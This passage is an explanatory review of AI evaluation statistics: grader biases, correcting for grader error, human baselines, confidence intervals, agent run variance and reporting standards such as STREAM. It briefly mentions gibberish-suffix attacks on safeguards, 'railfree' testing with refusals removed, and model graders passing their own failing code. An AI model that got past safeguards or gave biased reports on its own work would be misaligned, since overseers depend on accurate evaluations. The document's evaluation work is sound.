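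Norman and colleagues also found that graders which matched human preferences about 80% to 85% of the time had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties and the kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with the chance rate of one in three that they cite, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the reported range. An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless researchers state which items it covers.

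A more worrying bias for safety tests is that models tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the marking criteria. No doctor ranked the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were right. But if a model has learned something false, it will probably repeat the error in its answer and then miss it when marking.

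*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks that a program can mark. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 97% accurate as a grader. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two of the 12 graders. A majority vote among five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

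Other studies find less self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged lists of story requirements, which carry no writing style, and the preference disappeared when the models did not know who had chosen each list. Telling a model that it had chosen a list raised the score it gave, regardless of who had actually chosen it. The clinical study also found that an apparent preference for a model's own family disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. The size of the bias depends on the task, but hiding the author and choosing a grader from another company take little effort.

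Graders may also reward presentation. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average.

The evidence on whether graders favor longer answers is mixed. Soumik found that three graders preferred answers padded to nearly three times the length, one was neutral and one slightly preferred the shorter version. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. Soumik added padding to otherwise equivalent answers, whereas Norman and colleagues measured a correlation across ordinary pairs, in which longer answers may be better or worse for other reasons.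 A developer can test its own grader by padding some wrong answers and checking whether more of them pass.

### When the correction fails

These biases can make the correction inaccurate because they give a grader different error rates on different models. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the calibration sample has a different share of correct answers from the test, but it assumes the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. If the model being tested writes more persuasively than the one used for calibration, the grader may accept more of its wrong answers.

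*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a grader that reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's.

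The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. In the laboratory case J is 0.85, so errors grow by less than a fifth, but a J of 0.2 would multiply them by five.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with confidence intervals. PPI++ is a more robust method when J is low. It bases its estimate on experts' marks for a sample of that model's own answers and uses the grader's other verdicts only to refine it. On the biology questions, it got the direction right but still put Gemma's lead at about 14 points. With a grader that poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula. Graders have improved since these models came out, but the same algebra applies to them, and a new grader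 can still be poor at a hard subject.

The same problem can arise within one model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that some attacks on safeguards add strings of gibberish to a request. These may cause the model to produce nonsense that a grader counts as a successful attack, so the attack looks more effective than it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) suggests estimating error rates separately for regions where the grader performs differently. This helps if the evaluator knows which regions matter and has enough labels in each.

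### Human baselines

The procurement officer still can't tell from a corrected score of 86% whether the model is good at laboratory work. Developers often address this by comparing the model with people. Suppose the developer in the laboratory case set its threshold at 90% because "experts score 90%". Those experts might have been the two biologists who wrote the questions, or 30 outside experts who each had 20 minutes and no reference books. With a day and a library, those 30 might score 97%.

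In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such conditions matter for questions about images. They had 153 people answer questions from ten benchmarks. People were 67% accurate when they saw each image for less than a tenth of a second and read the question afterwards, and 81% accurate when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

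Most readers could not spot this. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced image benchmarks and found that about half had no human baseline, while another 28% gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit. Even the longer condition did not measure the best people can do, because participants could not zoom in. On a benchmark of small details in large images, they scored 61%, compared with a published human score of 99%.

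*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, asks developers to state the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It warns that small samples give noisy baselines. If three experts each answer 100 questions, they produce 300 answers, but a different three might have done much better or worse. The record should also include the time allowed, the tools and the pay. Pay matters because people on a flat fee may hurry, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work.

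*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, uses a more careful design to estimate how long tasks take skilled people. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. From about 460 attempts, METR kept 286 successful ones. The excluded attempts included failures, so the times describe only people who succeeded. If those who failed would have needed longer, the times understate how hard the tasks are for people.

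The grader can also distort a human baseline. Ansari and colleagues cite evidence that language models may rate clinical answers written by AI above those written by people, apparently because of their style. A developer that uses one grader for both sets of answers should therefore calibrate it separately on the human answers, or have experts grade both sets without knowing who wrote each answer.

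### What testing laboratories have that AI evaluators lack

Laboratories outside AI have long checked their instruments. ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, requires them to validate their methods, evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements, and monitor their results through means such as proficiency tests and comparisons with other laboratories. An accreditation body can assess a laboratory against the standard. Guidance from ILAC (2021), the international organisation for laboratory accreditation, encourages laboratories to report uncertainty routinely.

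AI evaluators could already adopt many of the practices laboratories use to check their measurements. Several teams could run their graders on the same 500 answers and compare the results, as laboratories do with identical samples. They could also recalibrate their graders on a schedule. Regular recalibration matters more for a grader than for a thermometer because a hosted model can change without notice.

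Traceability is much harder to copy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines it as an unbroken chain of calibrations leading to recognised standards, with an uncertainty at each stage. A laboratory's scales, for instance, are traceable through a series of reference weights to the definition of the kilogram. The chain for the laboratory grader stops at two biologists who disagreed on 8% of the answers. There is no agreed standard for a correct answer about a laboratory protocol, and another developer's biologists might apply a stricter standard.

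The difficulty comes only partly from "correct" being a category instead of a quantity. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) describes a 2024 ISO standard for reference materials with qualitative properties. When a producer assigns a property by comparison with another reference, the documentation has to name that reference. An AI counterpart might be a bank of answers that several expert panels had labelled, with the level of disagreement stated for each answer. The bank would have to stay private, because contamination affects graders too.

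Accredited testing does exist in the neighbouring field of biometrics. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that a French laboratory gained accreditation for its evaluations of biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity. Biometric testers have an advantage, however, because they can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person.

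An accredited AI laboratory could run a poor test correctly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly does not establish that the method supports the intended claim. It proposes separate validation institutions that would study the methods and supply shared testing materials. For the laboratory test, such an institution would have to check whether models that score above 90% give more dangerous help than models that score below it.

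## Reporting how uncertain a score is

The developer's score of 83% would probably change a little if the developer ran the same 100 questions again, and by more if the biologists wrote 100 new ones. Evaluators often publish a score without estimating either change. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that such a score might represent.

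### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a benchmark that a model answers correctly. Generalized accuracy is the expected share over the wider set of similar questions that the benchmark represents. The best estimate of both may be 83%, but they need different confidence intervals. The method for computing a 95% confidence interval gives a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For benchmark accuracy, repeating the test means running the same questions again, so the interval reflects only how much the model's answers vary between runs. For generalized accuracy, it also means drawing new questions, which makes the interval wider.

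The developer's threshold is about skill with laboratory protocols in general, so the developer needs the wider interval. The narrower one suits an engineer who wants to know whether an update changed a model's results on a fixed test.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows how the two kinds of randomness combine. If the model makes K attempts at each of n questions:

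variance of the score = (variation between questions + variation within questions / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of a score's variance, and it gives the typical size of the chance error in the score. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so variation between them doesn't add to the standard error.

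Suppose the model always answers 75 of the 100 questions correctly, always misses 9, and gets the other 16 right half the time. Its expected score is 83%. The variation within questions is 0.16 × 0.25, or 0.04, and the variation between them is about 0.10. The intervals are then:

| | One attempt per question | Five attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 83% ± 3.9 points | 83% ± 1.8 points |
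| Generalized accuracy | 83% ± 7.4 points | 83% ± 6.5 points |

Making five attempts at each question cuts the first interval by more than half but hardly changes the second, generalized interval. For the same cost, the developer could ask 500 questions once each, which would narrow the generalized interval to 3.3 points either way. A common mistake is to treat five attempts at each of 100 questions as 500 independent answers, which gives the same 3.3 points even though only 100 different questions were asked.

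Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual calculation gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

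Keller and colleagues also used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it assumes that each AI model has an ability, that each question has a difficulty, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

log(chance of a correct answer / chance of a wrong answer) = ability − difficulty

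The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Its accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond were about the same as those from simple averaging, but its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower.

It also estimates how hard each question is and how consistently a model answers it. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard questions were for the models. A subset of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguin data and one about logical fallacies. Success depended more on the question in the penguin task, while in the fallacy task models more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A user could therefore learn to avoid the harder penguin questions but would have more trouble predicting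 failures on the fallacy task.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, though evaluators can check some of them against the data. The method would be of little use for the laboratory test as it stands, because with only one model and one attempt per question, evaluators can't tell whether a wrong answer reflects a hard question or bad luck.

### An interval for 83 out of 100

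For a single attempt at each question, the usual standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or 3.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 75.6% to 90.4%, so the developer can't rule out a true rate of 90%. An alternative formula, which Wilson published in 1927, pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

With p = 0.83, n = 100 and z = 1.96, this gives 81.8% ± 7.3 points, or about 74% to 89%. The whole interval is now below the threshold, so two standard formulas have led to opposite conclusions. The developer should therefore name its formula in the dated plan.

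The Wilson interval is the better choice for a test of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed answers, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

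The usual formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the standard error is then zero. For a model that solves 20 out of 20 questions, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The reverse case matters for safety, because a model that gives no dangerous answers in 20 attempts could still have a true rate of dangerous answers as high as 16%.

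The developer's framework doesn't specify whether the 90% threshold applies to the score or to the upper end of its interval. If it applies to the score, a model that gets 89 out of 100 is below the threshold, even though its true rate could easily be above 90%. If the upper end has to be below 90%, the highest passing score is 84% on 100 questions and about 88% on 1,000. Only the stricter rule gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test.

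### Adding the grader's errors

The interval of 74% to 89% assumes that the grader made no mistakes. Correcting for its known error rates raised the estimate to about 86%, but those rates came from a sample and are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine the two sources of uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here t is the corrected rate, a is the grader's sensitivity, b is its specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration answers that experts marked wrong and correct. The developer's sample had 100 wrong answers and 400 correct ones. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval is about 77% to 95%. With only 100 answers of each kind, the interval would be 76% to 96%. Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples lowers the developer's interval to about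 75% to 94%.

All of these intervals include 90%, so the developer can no longer claim that the model is below the threshold. More expert labels would hardly narrow the intervals, because about 93% of the variance comes from having only 100 test questions.

An interval can include some of these sources of error and omit others, so Fiedler advises evaluators to state whether it reflects the choice of test questions, the calibration sample, repeated runs of the grader, or a combination. Many published intervals also leave out the choice of grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result. In this test and another of political ideology, ordinary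 standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

More data makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows around one grader's opinion. In Messing's simulations with Chatbot Arena data, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time with samples of 2,000 comparisons. His wider intervals include the uncertainty from using new graders and new prompts. He says they are too wide for an evaluator who only wants to know what a fixed panel of graders would conclude.

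### Questions that come in groups

The formulas for 83 out of 100 also assume that the questions are unrelated. Suppose instead that they cover 20 protocols with five questions each. A model that misunderstands a protocol will probably miss several of the questions about it, so the 100 answers contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. For groups of equal size, the design effect measures the loss:

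design effect = 1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within groups

With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, rising from 3.8 to 5.6 points. The developer effectively has about 45 independent questions, and Wilson's formula with n = 45 gives an interval of roughly 70% to 91%. The grouping alone leaves the claim unsupported, even before any correction for the grader.

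Miller gives a version for groups of any size and applies it to real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the correlation from the data, and outsiders can do so only if they know which questions are in the same group.

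Twenty protocols may also be too few for Miller's formula. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, the formula still gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly was accurate at every sample size they tried.

### Comparing two models

The procurement officer might be choosing between this model and a rival that scored 87 on the same 100 questions. Both models solved 80 of them and both missed 10. The first model alone solved 3 and the rival alone solved 7, so the four-point gap comes from ten questions.

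A paired comparison uses this information by calculating the difference on each question:

standard error of the difference = √[(share that only one model solved − difference²) / n]

The standard error of the rival's lead is √[(0.10 − 0.04²) / 100], or 3.1 points, so the interval for the lead is about −2 to 10 points. The officer can't conclude that the rival is better. Ten tosses of a fair coin split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time.

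Without the results for each question, the officer would have to treat the two scores as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be √(3.8² + 3.4²), or 5.0 points, and the interval would be −6 to 14. Pairing narrows the interval because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that developers publish paired differences whenever they compare models.

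Two scores can have overlapping intervals and still really differ, though readers often take overlap to mean that they don't. Suppose the models scored 83% and 87% on separate sets of 1,000 questions. Their intervals would be 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, which overlap, but the interval for the difference would be 0.9 to 7.1 points, which excludes zero. The overlap check in effect adds the two half-widths, as if both scores were likely to be off by the full amount in opposite directions. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty in the difference is smaller than that sum.

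The opposite mistake is to trust a gap between intervals that omit a large source of error. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, calculates its intervals from reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals for all 16 pairs overlapped. He describes rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty, which is right for generalized accuracy, though they may be adequate for benchmark accuracy under one harness. The overlaps make it doubtful that the four apparent leads would hold with different tasks or another harness, but they don't establish that the neighbouring models are equally good.

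### Many comparisons and the best of several

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one comparison but adds up quickly over many. If two equally good models are compared on 20 unrelated benchmarks, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which means using 99.75% intervals for each of the 20. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for comparing models on evaluations, including many models at once, and describes every routine in it as decades old.

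When a test checks whether a model has reached a danger threshold, the serious error is a false all-clear, which means concluding that the model is below the threshold when it has reached it. Suppose a developer tests 20 separate dangerous abilities and its model is exactly at the threshold for each one. For any one ability, there is about a 2.5% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval falls below the threshold and gives a false all-clear. The chance of at least one false all-clear across the 20 abilities is about 40%.

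Choosing among results after the fact has a similar effect. If someone runs K equally good tests and reports only the highest score, that score will be too high, on average, by the standard error times a factor that grows with K. The factor is about 1.2 for five tests, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. A developer that wrote five sets of 100 laboratory questions and reported the lowest score could expect it to be about 4.4 points too low. An ordinary interval around that score would not show that the developer had run four other sets.

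Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators let some companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Messing estimated that, with a median of 163 comparisons per model, luck alone could add 45 points to the best of 27 scores on the leaderboard's chess-style rating scale, enough to change the order of neighbouring models. He projected a gain of 10 points with 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch.

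Luck therefore explains less of the advantage on a leaderboard with many votes than the number of variants, 27, suggests. Some variants were probably better than others, and choosing the best is ordinary product development as long as the company releases that one. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it would. The risk of inflated scores is greater when a language model replaces the voters. With one grader and one prompt, Messing projects 41 points of inflation at the same number of votes, because extra votes don't average out a grader's quirks.

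### One success and consistent success

Agents vary more from run to run than models answering written questions, because a small early difference can change the steps they take later. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Under identical conditions, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero. If a developer reports a two-point improvement from single runs, the difference may be due to chance.

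Small improvements take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that a two-point gain on this benchmark takes about nine runs to detect and a one-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, and the same is true of the number of questions.

Repeated runs can also measure consistency, which an average hides. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, an agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Someone who can check the results and retry gets a success rate close to 52.9%, but a company that lets the agent work unsupervised should care more about the 15.5%.

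Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether consistency has improved along with accuracy. This is the full version of the study behind Princeton University's comment to NIST, and it covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted each task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA (165 general-assistant tasks) and a cleaned-up set of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers measured the consistency of outcomes with a simple formula:

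consistency on a task = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months, overall reliability (an average of consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence) improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Some parts improved more than the average, with recent models judging their own chances of success more accurately and breaking fewer rules.

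Twenty-six tasks is very few, and the researchers used a single harness for each benchmark. They also acknowledge that their way of combining the measures is subjective, so the overall trend is less informative than the separate results. Developers have since released stronger models.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested some of these newer models in November on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that four of the six attempts, picked at random, would all be correct. If a model was right five times out of six, its single-attempt score on that question is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts leave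 out the wrong answer, so its four-attempt score is 33%.

The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. They averaged 86% when the researchers required all 16 attempts to be correct, four at each of four variants. This rule also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts had to be correct.

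Much of that drop is expected when every attempt must succeed. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts had an independent 2.2% chance of failure, as its single-try score suggests, it would succeed 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. Its actual rate was 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six attempts and half from questions it sometimes got right.

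These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also never tested people for consistency. People scored 90.8% on a single try at one question from each family. If their errors were independent, they would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. The study is good evidence that single-try scores hide large differences between models, but weak evidence that models are less consistent than people.

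### Errors that no interval covers

All these calculations deal with chance variation in which questions the biologists wrote, how the model answered, and which answers ended up in the calibration sample. More data reduces these errors but doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong construct or fails to draw out what the model can do. If the developer asked 10,000 questions in the same way and again got 83%, the interval would be about 82% to 84%, but the safeguards would still block some answers, the token limit would still cut others short, and the questions would still leave out hands-on skill.

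Elicitation can affect a score more than sampling error does. The developer's four tuning prompts produced scores between 71% and 84% on the same 295 questions, where sampling error in a single score is about 4 to 5 points either way. An interval around the 71% score would have excluded 84%, and the intervals around both scores would have failed to account for a better fifth prompt.

Messing found a similar problem in a multiple-choice test. Four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for less than 3% of the variance. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to run too long and be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%. Messing reasonably excluded the fifth prompt because it no longer tested the same thing. But an evaluator who had used only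 that prompt could have calculated a narrow interval around a badly wrong score.

Evaluators should report problems like these next to the interval and, where they can quantify the effect, add a separate calculation. In the laboratory case, the Wilson interval is 74% to 89% if the five refusals and two cut-off answers are counted as wrong, and 83% to 94% if all seven are counted as right. Evaluators can't tell from the statistics which interval applies, but they can find out by rerunning the seven questions.

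## Writing the report and deciding what to withhold

The developer of the laboratory test now has a record of the run, an estimate of the grader's errors and an interval around the score. The procurement officer will see only what the developer publishes. Publishing the questions could help someone do harm, and later models could learn the answers. The developer therefore has to decide what a public report must contain and what can stay private while still letting readers judge the result.

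### Choosing a template

Several groups have published reporting templates with confusingly similar names. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological danger. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who carried out an evaluation and on what terms. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is Meta's questionnaire about how an evaluation works. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that appears wherever people can download or use the model. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that assembles a record from public sources.

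| Template | What it asks for | Whom it mainly serves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Threat, test design, elicitation, results, baselines and interpretation | Outside reviewers of safety claims | Other kinds of test, and whether the test was any good |
| Audit Cards | Who tested what and how, with what access, pay and outside review | Readers deciding whether to trust the evaluator | Technical details, which it leaves to other guides |
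| Eval Factsheets | 27 questions on a test's makers, purpose, data, grading and reliability | People who build or choose benchmarks | What happened when a particular model took the test |
| EvalCards | Languages tested, and the ability, metric and prompting behind each score | Users comparing models | Intervals, grader errors and human baselines |
| Evaluation Cards | 28 fields, filled mostly by software, none compulsory | Researchers and policy staff | Private tests and decisions that nobody published |

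The laboratory developer would do best to combine STREAM with the parts of Audit Cards about the evaluator. An EvalCard is easier to read, but it would show the 83% without an interval. It can also be hard to complete. Dhar and colleagues want every benchmark to have a score from a plain prompt without worked examples, so that readers can compare models. But their sample card for the model OLMo 2 includes such a score for only four of its ten benchmarks.

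Ghosh and colleagues' software is good at clarifying vague claims. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark to accuracy on a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It can show the same record in technical detail or as a plain summary, with warnings such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

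ISED refers evaluators to a template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but warns that rigid templates encourage gaming. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI (2026) used a layout worth copying, which puts its overall judgement, its own results and the developer's self-reported results side by side. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), the outline that preceded its 2026 draft templates, is mainly about documenting datasets and models. In it, NIST asked readers how to include descriptions of testing and which entries should be compulsory.

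### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria, but usually no more than 23 apply to one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for model graders. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for reaching a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

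To meet the criteria on threat relevance, the developer must describe the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability that would help. It must also explain which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that capability, and say whether it chose those scores before running the evaluation. It must give at least one example question with an answer and, for full credit, say whether the example is typical.

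For the test itself, the report needs the number of questions, the answer format, any departure from the benchmark designer's method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If a model graded the answers, the report has to name the model and describe its instructions. Full credit requires an example of the grader's prompt and a statistic measuring the grader's agreement with experts or another automated grader.

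The elicitation criteria cover the version tested, the safeguards that were on, any attempts to get past them, and the prompts, tools and limits. The developer must report at least a suitable summary of the results, such as the mean or maximum score, with a measure of uncertainty. It must also report results under different conditions, such as with and without safeguards, or state that it didn't test different conditions.

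A developer without a human baseline has to explain why it has none and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. Comparing each model only with earlier ones is risky, because a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous level of ability without anyone noticing.

The last group of criteria, on interpretation, asks for several things that the laboratory record doesn't contain:

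- the conclusion about risk, and how it affected the developer's decisions
- the results that would have changed that conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance
- a forecast of how much better the model might perform within three to six months, as people find better ways to use it
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
- any notable uncertainty or disagreement about what they meant

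The procurement officer would probably interpret the 83% differently after learning that the safety team had two days to consider it, or that one of the biologists had argued for stronger safeguards.

STREAM scores only the quality of the reporting, so a high score is no reason to believe a model is safe. The laboratory developer could have earned full credit for grader validation before doing any, by stating that nobody had compared the grader with experts and briefly explaining why. That is reasonable, because the reader learns about the weakness. The standard also excludes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and has only preliminary advice on uplift studies.

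### Applying STREAM to a recent report

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is a short public summary of tests on an OpenAI model. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation, and two of its staff helped write STREAM. It had access to several checkpoints, or saved versions, and presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a "railfree" version of it. Without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, the model scored approximately 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Here is how that passage compares with five of the criteria:

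| Criterion | What the passage gives | What full credit would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A launch candidate, as described to SecureBio | Whether it was identical to the released model, or an estimate of the difference |
| Safeguards | The railfree version had no system-level guardrails and no trained refusals | The safeguards on the launch candidate, any attempts to bypass them, and the effect of refusals |
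| Elicitation | No Codex harness for this score | Prompts, tools, sampling method and limits |
| Answer format | The name of the test | Which version of the test, and how it was scored |
| Uncertainty | "Approximately" | A confidence interval and the number of runs |

The answer format could reverse a comparison with an older model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) write in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI reported scores of 59% on this test for both o3 and its predecessor o1. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A score of 54% is 10 points better than o3's in the recommended format but 5 points worse in the easier one. SecureBio presumably used the format it recommends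 for the 54% score, but the report should specify this.

SecureBio's separate technical report contains all the scores and a full description of the methods, so the gaps in the summary shouldn't be used to judge SecureBio's transparency. Under STREAM's single-document rule, a fair scoring would have to start from that report. But a busy procurement officer is most likely to read the summary, and adding the format and an interval to it would take one more sentence.

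### How complete published reports are

Reed and colleagues scored three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which they had helped to write. For most tests, two of them scored independently, then all three settled any disagreements. The companies could object before publication. In the report on OpenAI's o3, one test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria and another met 8 of 22. The best results in the other two reports were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

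There were seven criteria that no report met even partly. For instance, none gave an example question or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Other items appeared in one report but not another, so the companies could improve by copying each other. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

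These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so typical reporting was probably worse. All three came out before STREAM, so their scores can't show whether the standard has helped. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and called for others to repeat the exercise on newer ones.

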